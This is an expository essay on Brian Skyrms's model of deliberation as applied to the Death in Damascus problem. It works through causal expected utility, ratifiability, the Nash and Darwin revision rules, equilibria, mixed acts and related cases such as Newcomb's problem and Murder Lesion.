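# Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation and the Death in Damascus problem

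## Death in Damascus and the shifting advice of causal decision theory

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses when the outcome is uncertain. A man must spend tomorrow in one of two cities. Death will be waiting in one of them, and has probably foreseen which one the man will pick. Once the man leans towards either city, he has reason to think Death is there, and so reason to prefer the other. Gibbard and Harper (1978) introduced the problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, alongside one of the first statements of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge acts by their expected effects.

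Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher, addressed problems of this kind in a 1982 paper and in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising his opinion about what he will do until he has no further reason to change it. In Death in Damascus, this happens when the man thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. Philosophers still disagree about what he should do once he reaches that state, and some doubt that he should deliberate this way at all.

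### The appointment book

In the story, a man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised, then recovers his composure and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. When Death knocks the next day on the door of the room where he is hiding, the man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies, "that is why I was surprised to see you yesterday", because he had known he was to find the man in Aleppo.

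Gibbard and Harper took the tale from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, by way of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra*, which prints Maugham's version at the front. Brad Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces other versions, set in other cities, back to the ninth century and suspects there were earlier ones.

The two philosophers added an account of how Death works and assumed that the man knows it. Death goes by an appointment book that lists a time and a place for each person. A person dies if and only if the book correctly gives the city where he will be at the listed time. Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and the book already has an entry for the man for tomorrow.

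The problem arises because the man's choice tonight can't change the book's entry but is strong evidence of what it is. The entry is weeks old, and the book's predictions are good. Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, and the book is right with probability 0.9 whichever city he ends up in.

### Causal and evidential expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.

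Causal decision theorists start from the states of the world that the agent cannot influence. To calculate an act's causal expected utility, written U, they multiply the value the act would have in each state by the agent's current credence in that state, and add up the results. The credences are unconditional, meaning that the agent does not first suppose that he performs the act. This formula is close to the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to Skyrms. Gibbard and Harper instead used credences in conditionals such as "if I were to go to Aleppo, Death would be there". Both formulas give the same result here, because the man's journey has no effect on the book. His credence in that conditional is therefore his credence that the book has him down for Aleppo.

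His credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo is q, and his credence that Death is waiting in Damascus is 1 − q.

| | Death is in Aleppo (credence q) | Death is in Damascus (credence 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Reading along the rows gives:

U(Aleppo) = 0 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10(1 − q)

U(Damascus) = 10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q

The two values always add up to 10, so any change in q that raises one city's value lowers the other's by the same amount. Aleppo is better when q is below one half, and Damascus is better when q is above it.

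Evidential expected utility uses credences conditional on the act instead. Given that the man goes to Aleppo, his credence that Death is there is 0.9, so going has an evidential value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The same calculation for Damascus also gives 1, so a follower of evidential decision theory faces a tie whichever way he is leaning. To a causal theorist, that value measures how bad the news would be if the man learned where he was going, rather than what going would do for him given the entry already in the book.

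### How the ranking reverses

The formulas for U contain q but not the man's opinion about his own choice. That opinion gets in by another door. Let p be his credence that he will end up going to Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo either because the man will go there and the book is right, or because he will stay and the book is wrong, so

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

Suppose he at first thinks he will probably stay in Damascus, with p at 0.3. Then q is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. Going to Aleppo is worth 6.6 and staying in Damascus 3.4, so according to causal decision theory he should go. He sees this, and because he normally does what he thinks best, he now expects to go. Suppose p rises to 0.8. Then q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, which makes Aleppo worth 2.6 and Damascus 7.4, so he should stay. If seeing this lowers p far enough, going to Aleppo is again worth more.

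Nobody has told the man anything between one calculation and the next, and the entry in Death's book has not changed. His only new evidence is which way he is leaning. Since Death is good at predicting him, this is also evidence about where Death will be.

Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, states the pattern as two inequalities: Damascus has the higher causal expected utility whenever the man's credence in going to Aleppo exceeds one half, and Aleppo has it whenever his credence in staying exceeds one half. The ranking reverses in this way as long as Death's predictions are more than 50 per cent reliable. If the book were right only 51 per cent of the time, a man with p at 0.8 would have q at 0.506, and Damascus would still have the higher expected utility, 5.06 against 4.94. More reliable predictions would make the difference larger.

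### Neither city is ratifiable

This condition is usually called decision instability, and the standard test for it is ratifiability. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory, proposed the test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). His idea was that a decision should still look right to someone who has made it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. Jeffrey wanted to use it to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal verdicts, but Paul Weirich and William Harper soon restated it in causal terms. In their version, an act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that one has decided on it. In the notation of Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, X is ratifiable if and only if U<sub>X</sub>(X) ≥ U<sub>X</sub>(X′)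 for every alternative X′, where the subscript means that the agent evaluates both acts on the assumption that he will do X.

Neither city passes the test for ratifiability. On the supposition that the man has decided to go to Aleppo, q is 0.9, so going is worth 1 and staying is worth 9. On the supposition that he has decided to stay in Damascus, q is 0.1, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth 9. The evidential sums also gave each city a value of 1, but they compared Aleppo on one supposition with Damascus on the other. The ratifiability test compares both cities on the same supposition, and in each case the rejected city is better by 8.

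The man's difficulty is more than a tie arising from the symmetry of the example, because a small preference for one city does not remove it. In a variant that Armendt takes from Reed Richter, the man dislikes travel, so staying is slightly better than going, other things being equal. If this adds 1 to the value of both outcomes of staying, then Damascus is worth 2 and Aleppo is still worth 9 once he supposes that he has decided to stay. With these numbers, the bonus would have to reach 8 before staying became ratifiable.

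So a rule that permitted only ratifiable acts would leave him no permissible option, at least if he must choose between the two cities and cannot decide by tossing a coin whose result Death is unable to foresee. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, concluded that an act can be rational without being ratifiable. He thought it a poor objection to choosing one city that the other would then look better, if the same objection applies to the other. That seems right, but it does not tell the man how to compare his options while he is still deciding.

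### Why Newcomb's problem is stable

Decision theorists were familiar with highly reliable predictors before 1978. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, considers a predictor who is right nine times in ten. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking only the closed box has an evidential value of 900,000 and taking both has an evidential value of 101,000.

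For the causal calculation, let m be the agent's credence that the million is in the closed box. Taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000m, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. The difference is 1,000 for any value of m, because the agent who takes both boxes gets the extra thousand whatever the predictor predicted. Decision theorists call this dominance.

Here too the agent's leanings are evidence about the prediction. As she becomes surer that she will take both boxes, m falls, which lowers the expected payoff of both options equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If she supposes that she has decided on both boxes, m is 0.1, and she expects 101,000 from taking both and 100,000 from taking only the closed one, so the decision is ratifiable. As Armendt observes, deliberation of this kind leads her to high confidence that she will take both boxes and that the closed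 one is empty. She may regret that, but she has no reason to switch.

Neither act dominates in Death in Damascus. Which city is better depends entirely on what Death predicted, and choosing either city is evidence that Death predicted it, which would make it the wrong choice. A causal decision theorist who is comfortable taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore still be at a loss in Damascus, because the dominance argument used against evidentialists does not apply.

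### Skyrms's demons

Skyrms's 1982 paper "Causal Decision Theory" contains a "mean demon" example that, according to Armendt, has the same form as Death in Damascus. It also contains a "nice demon" example. In Weirich's version of the nice demon, the agent chooses between A and B. She gets 1 if she does A and the demon predicted A, 2 if she does B and the demon predicted B, and nothing if the demon predicted wrongly. In this case, leaning towards an act makes that act look better. Both acts are ratifiable, and an agent who starts out nearly certain of A could become even more certain of A as she deliberates, although Weirich thinks B is plainly the rational choice.

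Leaning toward an act thus makes it less attractive with one demon and more attractive with the other. In both cases, a single calculation of expected utilities is not enough to determine what the agent will come to prefer, because her leanings affect her credences about the prediction, which change the values of the acts and so her leanings again. Skyrms built his model to follow this loop. Harper dates the project to the 1982 paper, where Skyrms compared how deliberation runs when the agent evaluates acts evidentially with how it runs when she evaluates them causally.

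### Which credences should the man act on?

Causal expected utility is relative to an agent's credences at a time, and the man in Damascus changes his credences as he deliberates. One version of causal decision theory uses the credences he had before he began deliberating, which stay fixed. On this version, with p at 0.3, he should go to Aleppo. But by the time he sets out, he knows that he is going, has q near 0.9, and believes that he would be much safer in Damascus. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, writes that he knows of nobody who has defended this version, and suggests calling it "unreflective". Dmitri Gallow, in a comment on the same piece, reports having heard people defend it in conversation.

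Armendt answers that a rational choice should rest on all of the agent's relevant beliefs at the time he makes it. This rules out relying on out-of-date credences, and it is hard to dispute. Taken alone, though, it has an awkward result, which Gallow spells out. If the right act is always the one with the higher U at that moment, then it is impermissible for a man to do what he is confident he will do, whether that is going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus.

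According to Harper's 2022 chapter, James Joyce, another defender of causal decision theory, takes the stricter view that an agent should act on his present assessment only if it already includes all the freely available evidence relevant to what his acts are likely to cause. Someone who acts on the first calculation is like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one face down in front of him. In Damascus, the first calculation is itself a source of evidence. Skyrms made the general point in his 1990 book, where he wrote that "the very process of deliberation may generate information" that bears on the expected utilities, and that an agent who can make the effort will use that information to calculate again.

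For the man in Damascus, each round of deliberation seems only to reverse the conclusion of the last. If he is to act on the credences he has once further deliberation would give him no new information, such credences must exist, and he needs a way to reach them before morning.

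## How Skyrms's model works and where it ends in Death in Damascus

Skyrms represents an undecided agent by her credences in her own acts at one stage of deliberation, and calls these credences her state of indecision. For the man in Damascus, this state is a single number, p, his credence that he will go to Aleppo.

### One round of deliberation

Suppose the man starts with p at 0.6. His formula for q simplifies to 0.8p + 0.1, so his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.58. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 4.2 to him, and staying in Damascus is worth 5.8.

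Next he compares each city's expected utility with his status quo value, which is the average of the two expected utilities weighted by his current act credences, or 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 4.84. This is what he could expect if he had to stop deliberating now and his current credences gave the chances of his going and staying. Damascus is above 4.84 and Aleppo is below it, so he lowers p. Lowering p also lowers q, which is the information feedback, and he repeats the comparison with new expected utilities for both cities.

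Skyrms allows any rule for revising p that seeks the good. As Harper sets it out, such a rule may raise an act's credence only if the act beats the status quo value, and it must raise the total credence of all the acts that do. With two cities, p therefore moves towards whichever city currently looks better, but the conditions don't fix how far.

The man adjusts p by degrees, rather than simply staying in Damascus, which is worth more, because he has not yet used the evidence that his own calculation produced. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a lecture on Skyrms's book, presents using such evidence as a requirement of coherence, under which an agent who gives any positive probability to feedback changing her decision will keep deliberating. I. J. Good had proved that an agent should welcome free information before she chooses, and Skyrms generalised the theorem. The argument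 assumes that the agent loses little or nothing by deliberating, so a man who is short of time might reasonably stop sooner.

### The Nash and Darwin rules

Skyrms worked mostly with two rules. The first adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It uses the covetability of each act X, written cov(X), which is the amount by which the act's value exceeds the status quo value, or zero if it doesn't.

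new p(X) = (k × p(X) + cov(X)) / (k + the sum of cov over all acts)

In his lecture, Pacuit calls the constant k the "index of caution". The larger k is, the more slowly the agent changes her mind. In the man's first round, Damascus has a covetability of 5.8 − 4.84 = 0.96 and Aleppo has a covetability of 0. With k at 10, p, his credence in going to Aleppo, falls to 6 / 10.96 = 0.547. In the next round q is 0.538, Aleppo is worth 4.62 and Damascus 5.38, and p falls to 0.526.

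Skyrms took the second rule, which he called the Darwin rule, from evolutionary game theory, where strategies that do better than average become more common.

new p(X) = p(X) × U(X) / status quo value

Starting from 0.6, this gives 0.6 × 4.2 / 4.84 = 0.521. The formula has the shape of Bayes' theorem, with U(X) in place of the probability of the evidence given X. Pacuit explains that the deliberator has no proposition stating what he has learned from his calculations, so he has no true likelihoods to use. The rule assumes instead that the better an act now looks, the more strongly the new information favours his doing it.

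The table follows p through four rounds, with a third column for a much less cautious user of the Nash rule.

| Round | Nash, k = 10 | Darwin | Nash, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.504 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.845 |

The speeds depend partly on how one writes down the utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten affects the Nash rule in the same way as dividing k by ten. Multiplication doesn't affect the Darwin rule, but that rule requires utilities that are not negative, and adding a constant to all of them slows it down. With survival at 40 and death at 30, the man's preferences would be the same, but his first Darwin step would take p only from 0.6 to 0.589.

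The Darwin rule also cannot raise an act's credence from zero, since zero times anything is zero. If the man is certain that he will go to Aleppo, p remains at 1 even though staying is worth 9 and going only 1. The Nash rule with k at 10 would cut p to 0.556. According to Harper, Skyrms thought this made the Darwin rule more consistent with Bayesian updating, which never changes a credence of 0 or 1 either. A second defence, that an agent who is certain of what she will do has no need to deliberate, seems weak when the man can see that the other city is nine times better. It is safer to assume that he starts with some doubt.

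### Why p stops at one half

The difference in utility between the two cities, U(Damascus) − U(Aleppo), is 20q − 10. Substituting 0.8p + 0.1 for q gives 16(p − 0.5), which is zero only when p is 0.5. At that point q is also 0.5, and both cities and the status quo are worth 5. No act beats the status quo, so no rule that seeks the good will change p, and the man has reached a deliberational equilibrium. The equilibrium would be at p = 0.5 for any reliability above one half, because the problem is symmetric.

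As Pacuit states it, Skyrms's general result is that if information feedback is continuous, so that small changes in act credences make only small changes in credences about the world, then any rule that seeks the good has an equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of every other such rule. The second part follows from the definition of seeking the good. If some act beats the status quo value, the rule must raise the credence of such acts. If none does, the rule may not raise any act's credence, and since the credences add up to 1, it cannot lower any.

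The first part holds here because the gap is −8 when p is 0 and +8 when p is 1, and a continuous quantity can't get from one to the other without passing through zero. Without continuity, there might be no value of p at which deliberation settles. Suppose the man believed that Death's entry depended only on which way he was leaning, so that q was 0.1 whenever p was below one half and 0.9 otherwise. No value of p would then make the cities equally good, and he would always have a reason to change his mind.

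### When deliberation overshoots

An equilibrium can exist without the agent ever reaching it. In the last column of the table, the man reacts so strongly to each calculation that he jumps past 0.5 every time, and the jumps grow until p settles into a permanent swing between about 0.854 and 0.146. In this example, every round brings p closer to one half from any starting point if k is above 2, but if k is below 2 the man swings forever unless he begins at exactly one half. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), Wolfgang Schwarz's online simulator of the Nash rule, includes Death in Damascus among its examples and advises users to increase k if they don't reach an equilibrium.

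Sona Ghosh found the same problem in Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case while doing calculations for Harper's 2022 chapter. In this case, a woman considers shooting a rival but knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Under the Nash rule with k set to 1, the woman's credence that she would shoot ended up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.86.

Skyrms proved two convergence results for such problems in appendices to the same chapter. The first concerns deliberation in continuous time, where p moves smoothly and the rule sets its direction and speed. P falls when it is above the equilibrium and rises when it is below, so its distance from the equilibrium always shrinks. Any smooth rule that seeks the good therefore brings the man to one half from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. He never changes direction on the way, so, as Armendt points out, the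 oscillations often described in Death in Damascus do not occur in continuous deliberation.

In discrete time, the extreme case is a man who becomes certain of whichever city currently looks better. His p goes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Skyrms thought it would be strange if the man failed to notice this cycle, so he gave him a little memory. Each time the man crosses the equilibrium and comes back, he reduces the size of his later moves by a fixed fraction, for example by half. Skyrms showed that this "tempering" makes the all-or-nothing rule converge, along with a large class of other rules, including the Nash and Darwin rules.

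The continuous result strongly supports one half as the end point because it needs so few assumptions about the rule. The discrete result needs the extra assumption that the man takes smaller steps after a cycle. Causal decision theory does not require this, although it is sensible. If he is moderately cautious, he does not need to do it. At k = 10, he is within 0.01 of equilibrium after four rounds and never overshoots.

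### Adding a cost of travel

The even split results from the symmetry between the cities. Suppose the journey lowers the man's payoff by 1, whether or not he survives. Going to Aleppo is now worth 9 − 10q and staying is still worth 10q, so the two are equal when q is 0.45. Solving 0.45 = 0.8p + 0.1 gives p = 0.4375. There, each city is worth 4.5, and the man thinks he is somewhat more likely to stay than to go.

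A preference for staying therefore shifts the equilibrium without making him decide. If the journey lowers his payoff by c, the equilibrium is at p = (8 − c)/16, which reaches zero when c is 8, the same value at which staying becomes ratifiable. Below 8, deliberation leaves him undecided, even if he strongly prefers to avoid the trip.

Armendt mentions another way of breaking the symmetry: making Death better at predicting one choice than the other. If Death were right 90 per cent of the time about a man who goes to Aleppo but only 60 per cent of the time about one who stays, q would be 0.5p + 0.4. Without a travel cost, the cities are still equal when q is 0.5, but p is then only 0.2. At equilibrium, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo has the value needed for this to be true.

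### Jeffrey's rule and Harper's complaint

In all of these calculations, however often the man changes his mind, his credence that Death is in Aleppo remains 0.9 conditional on his going there and 0.1 conditional on his staying. Skyrms remarks in his 2022 appendix that people usually assume this. This assumption makes the revision of q an instance of Jeffrey's rule, the standard method for updating when experience changes an agent's credences in a set of alternatives without making her certain of any of them. She keeps her credences conditional on each alternative and averages them, weighting each by her new credence in that alternative.

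Skyrms's model does not always obey Jeffrey's rule in games, where the uncertain state of the world is what the other players will do, and each player updates by going through the others' calculations as well as her own. Harper tested this on a small game in which one player can comply or defy and the other can be aggressive or back down. Between two rounds of Darwin deliberation, the first player's credence that she would defy rose from 0.545 to 0.624, and her credence that her opponent would back down rose from 0.692 to 0.782. Under Jeffrey's rule, the same two conditional credences would have to produce both 0.692 and 0.782. Harper solved the equations and found that the first player's credence in her opponent's backing down, given that she defied, would have to be 1.2, which is impossible because a credence cannot be greater than 1.

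Skyrms had anticipated the worry in his 1990 book. He wrote that learning by deliberation is unusual because "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". He preferred to treat it as a black box that takes in old credences and puts out new ones, and he relied on general results about when such changes are coherent. Harper replied that this approach doesn't explain how the new credences come about in as much detail as Jeffrey's account does.

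The complaint does not affect the calculations for Death in Damascus. Death does not deliberate alongside the man, since the entry is weeks old, and q follows from p by Jeffrey's rule in every round. But this holds only because the conditional credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and there is a serious argument that they should not stay fixed.

### If the correlation fades

The argument comes from Ellery Eells, who wanted to show that evidential decision theory, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He reasoned that whatever makes a rational agent predictable must influence her choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, because her self-knowledge, which Eells called a "metatickle", already includes the evidence the act seemed to carry.

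In his 1982 paper, Skyrms tested whether deliberation would take an evidential agent there. In Huttegger's reconstruction, Skyrms let the correlation between act and prediction stay strong while the agent was undecided and fade as she became nearly certain of either act. An undecided agent first moves towards taking one box, because the correlation makes that look much better. As she nears certainty, the correlation weakens until taking both boxes looks just as good. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, this happens when the two conditional credences differ by only 0.001. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The result depends on where she begins, because an agent who starts out sufficiently confident of taking both boxes will end up certain of it.

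Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent feels an urgency to act, and so avoids states of indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's beliefs, her preferences or evidential decision theory. I think the objection succeeds, because the model changes the theory that Eells set out to defend. Huttegger's own proposal keeps Skyrms's rule for act credences. In it, the conditional credences approach each other as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is close to a decision. When the two acts look equally good, the agent keeps examining her own attitudes, the correlation weakens further, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

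In Death in Damascus, a fading correlation would upset the equilibrium for a causal agent too. Suppose the correlation vanished when the man's p was 0.6 and his q was 0.58. Because q would no longer change with p, Damascus would remain worth 5.8 and Aleppo 4.2, and he would become certain of staying. If it vanished when p was 0.3 and q was 0.34, he would become certain of going. He would settle on a pure act in either case, but which one would depend on when the correlation vanished.

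Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied Huttegger's model to an evidential agent who faces a travel cost of 1. Khan assumed that the two conditional credences approach each other at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. The agent prefers to stay if the sum is above 0.9 and to go if it is below. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1, so she becomes certain of staying, whatever the initial value of p. Without the travel cost, the threshold is also 1, so both cities look equally good throughout and p never changes.

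Khan concludes that Huttegger's reconciliation of the two theories does not carry over from Newcomb's problem to Death in Damascus, because a causal agent with fixed conditional credences ends up with its credence split between the two acts. The conclusion holds, but one of Khan's figures seems to be wrong. For a reliability of 0.99, Khan reports the causal agent's final credence in going as 0.474, but calculating it from the paper's payoffs gives 0.449.

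The contrast is less sharp if the causal agent's conditional credences converge as well. When both reach 0.5, so does q. If travelling lowers his payoff by 1, staying is then worth 5 and going 4, so he too becomes certain of staying. If it doesn't, the cities are tied at every value of p, and p keeps the value it has when the correlation disappears. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, argue more generally that a decision problem can leave some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined.

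Whether the man should keep his conditional credences at 0.9 depends on what he thinks Death knows. If Death predicts his choice only from beliefs and desires that the man can discover by reflection, Eells's argument applies and the correlation should weaken as he deliberates. But Huttegger accepts that an agent may reasonably believe that a predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. If the man believes this about Death, he has good reason to hold his conditional credences fixed, and his deliberation will leave him at one half.

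## What the agent should do when deliberation ends in a tie

Deliberation leaves the man with a credence of 0.5 that he will go to Aleppo, and each city has an expected utility of 5. He still has to be in one of them tomorrow, and Skyrms's account of how credences change doesn't explain how he picks one when his credences are evenly split.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, asks whether the agent's credences at equilibrium only describe what he expects to do or also constrain what he does. If they only describe it, the man is indifferent between the cities and can pick either, and his credence of one half has no bearing on which he picks. If they constrain it, the equilibrium is a mixed act, and he goes to Aleppo with probability one half.

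### Half confidence and a coin toss

Being half confident of each city is different from deciding to toss a coin. A man who tosses a coin has decided to go wherever it indicates, with a known chance of each city. A half-confident man may have no coin and may not know yet what he will do. If Death cannot foresee how the coin will land, tossing it gives the man an even chance of survival. Half confidence alone does not change his conditional credences, so he still expects Death to find him nine times in ten.

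Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argued that deliberation turns even credence in the two acts into an even chance of doing each. Whenever the man leans toward one city, he reasons himself back to one half. If his reasoning controls his intentions, Harper thought, he has made himself into a chance device with even odds, and if he then had to choose, or chose on a whim, he would carry out a mixed act without a coin. Schwarz describes Skyrms's model similarly: indecision causes an act through a process that is chancy, at least from the agent's perspective, with chances that match his inclinations. The step from credence to chance is open to doubt, since a man can be half confident that he will do something when his habits have already settled whether he will.

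Mixed acts gave Harper a ratifiable option. If the man decides to toss a fair coin, his q is 0.5, so the toss and each city are all worth 5 and he has no reason to switch. Tossing a coin weighted 60 to 40 towards Aleppo is not ratifiable, because q would be 0.58 and staying would be worth 5.8 against 4.84 for the toss. Harper assumed that Death can predict which mixed act the man chooses but not how it turns out. On that assumption, a fair coin also guarantees the man an expected 5 wherever Death is waiting, which is why game theory recommends it.

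When one city is more attractive than the other, the two arguments for the fair coin no longer support the same mixture. Harper considered a bonus of 5 for staying, on a scale where survival is worth 100 more than death, and wrote that deliberation would still stop at one half. A fair coin does still give the best guarantee. But if Death is almost never wrong, as Harper supposed, the cities tie and deliberation stops when the agent's credence in staying is 0.525.

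Harper's general rule was to choose, among the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility. The rule can give terrible advice if mixed acts are excluded, as in Skyrms's shell game. A very good predictor has put money under three shells. If he predicted that the agent would take shell 1, he put ten cents under it and nothing under the others. If he predicted shell 2, he put $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If he predicted shell 3, he put $20 there and $200 under shell 2. The only ratifiable pure act is to take shell 1, which yields ten cents. But taking shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third is also ratifiable, and its expected value is about $73. An agent who deliberates as Skyrms describes arrives at this mixture unless she starts out almost certain that she will take shell 1.

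Weirich objected in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that the proposal depends on the agent's being free to randomise. He had earlier imagined a Death who knows when a man uses a mixed act and finds him wherever he is. Tossing a coin is then worth 0, and the man has no ratifiable option. A small fee for tossing has a similar effect, because a toss that costs 0.1 is worth 4.9 when each city is worth 5. Harper called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Armendt thinks that a ban on randomising restricts the agent artificially, but he also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. The warning seems more important here, since the man's only options in Gibbard and Harper's story are the two cities.

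### Foreseeable regret

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) tried to do without the coin. He started from a maxim he named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person cannot foresee regretting her decisions. The man violates it whichever city he chooses, since neither choice is ratifiable.

Arntzenius's solution is a mixed decision, but he uses the term in an unusual sense. On his tentative view, making a mixed decision is just having certain credences in one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He did not want to rely on a real chance device because people hardly ever have one, and because someone who did would face a different problem, with a separate pure act for each setting of the device. His theory therefore evaluates an agent's credences about her acts but not the acts themselves, which he admits is "odd, to say the least".

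Arntzenius also thinks that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium all along, since she would never have had the wrong credences. To him, Skyrms's process is only a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. A principle that he borrows from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for another purpose supports this view. Under this principle, a person's current credence should equal the credence she expects to have later. A man at p = 0.6 who knows Skyrms's model can foresee that he will end up at 0.5, so he should be there already.

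Another advantage of setting the process aside is that when a problem has several equilibria, Arntzenius can require the agent to be in the one with the highest utility. With Skyrms's nice demon, she should therefore be certain of the option worth 2, even if she was at first inclined towards the one worth 1.

The maxim protects the man less than it seems to. At equilibrium he knows that he will soon find himself either on the road to Aleppo or still in Damascus, and that he will then value the other city at 9 and his own at 1. So he can foresee wishing that he had chosen differently, even though he doesn't yet know which city he will wish he had chosen. Arntzenius could reply that this is not regret about the decision, because the decision was only a set of credences, but that reply works only for someone who already accepts his odd definition of a decision.

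Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects to the way Arntzenius values mixtures. Plommer imagines a gambler about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim. A coin toss determines whether both are cats or both are dogs. A friend proposes that the gambler must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Either bet alone would be fair, but under this arrangement the gambler is certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two bets gives the wrong answer because the fact that selects the bet is correlated with the fact that decides whether it wins. In Death in Damascus, averaging the values of the two cities gives 5, which is correct if the man breaks the tie with a coin that Death cannot foresee, but wrong if Death can foresee how he breaks it. Plommer concludes that mixed decisions fail in many unstable problems, and tentatively prefers James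 Joyce's account.

### Using the evidence before acting

Joyce (2012) also wants the man to reach equilibrium, but his reason is that an agent must use all the free evidence before acting, a requirement he calls Full Information, rather than anything to do with regret. In Damascus, that evidence runs out only when p reaches one half. According to Armendt's summary, only then can expected utilities properly guide the man, and causal decision theory endorses the same choices throughout deliberation as it does at that point. Both cities and any mixture of them are then tied, so he may pick whichever he likes.

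The agent knows he will regret going to whichever city he chooses. Joyce does not count this against his choice, and Armendt agrees.

Full Information raises a difficulty about slow journeys. Once the man has picked Aleppo, he has new evidence about where Death is and the whole ride to think about it. If Full Information still applies, he must deliberate again, and p will drift back to one half. His pick seems to settle the matter only if he can no longer turn back or has some reason not to reopen the question.

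Armendt imposes no such requirement. On his view, the agent's current credences determine which act is right, whether or not deliberation has reached equilibrium. The advice may change from one moment to the next, but he regards each change as an update on relevant new information, not as an admission that the earlier advice was wrong.

Armendt also thinks that an agent who deliberates always gives up something, if only the chance to do something else, so no sensible theory can demand that the agent continue to equilibrium no matter what. For problems like this one, he recommends the shortcut "just pick". Someone who recognises the pattern knows that deliberation would end in a tie and doesn't need to work out exactly where. This saves the most effort in asymmetric problems, where the equilibrium is hard to calculate. When there are many options, the agent may first need to rule out those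 that would not be tied, and the shortcut doesn't help with that.

### Should Mary shoot?

Egan's Murder Lesion case puts more pressure on these views, because many people think it has a right answer. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is a good shot, but most shooters have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) judged that shooting is irrational and that causal decision theory is wrong to endorse it. Egan held that, except with some payoffs, it is irrational to choose the option one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Egan conceded that some people don't have the intuition that shooting is irrational, and had no replacement theory.

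In Joyce's version, Alfred is a despot and Mary, the shooter, has no moral qualms. Shooting is worth −30 to someone with the lesion and 10 to someone without it, and refraining is worth 0 either way. Mary's initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she should shoot. But as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion rises too. When that credence reaches 0.25, shooting is worth −7.5 + 7.5 = 0, and the two options tie.

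The table shows her in several states. Her credence in the lesion is 0.9 given that she shoots and 0.1 given that she refrains. These conditional credences, taken from Death in Damascus, link her credence in the lesion to her credence in shooting. The last column applies a rule for risk-averse agents that Solomon uses.

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of shooting if risk-averse |
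|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.125 | 0.20 | 2 | −4.4 |
| 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −26 | −29.6 |

With these numbers, Mary thinks at equilibrium that she is more than four times as likely to refrain as to shoot. Joyce would still permit her to shoot, because the options are tied.

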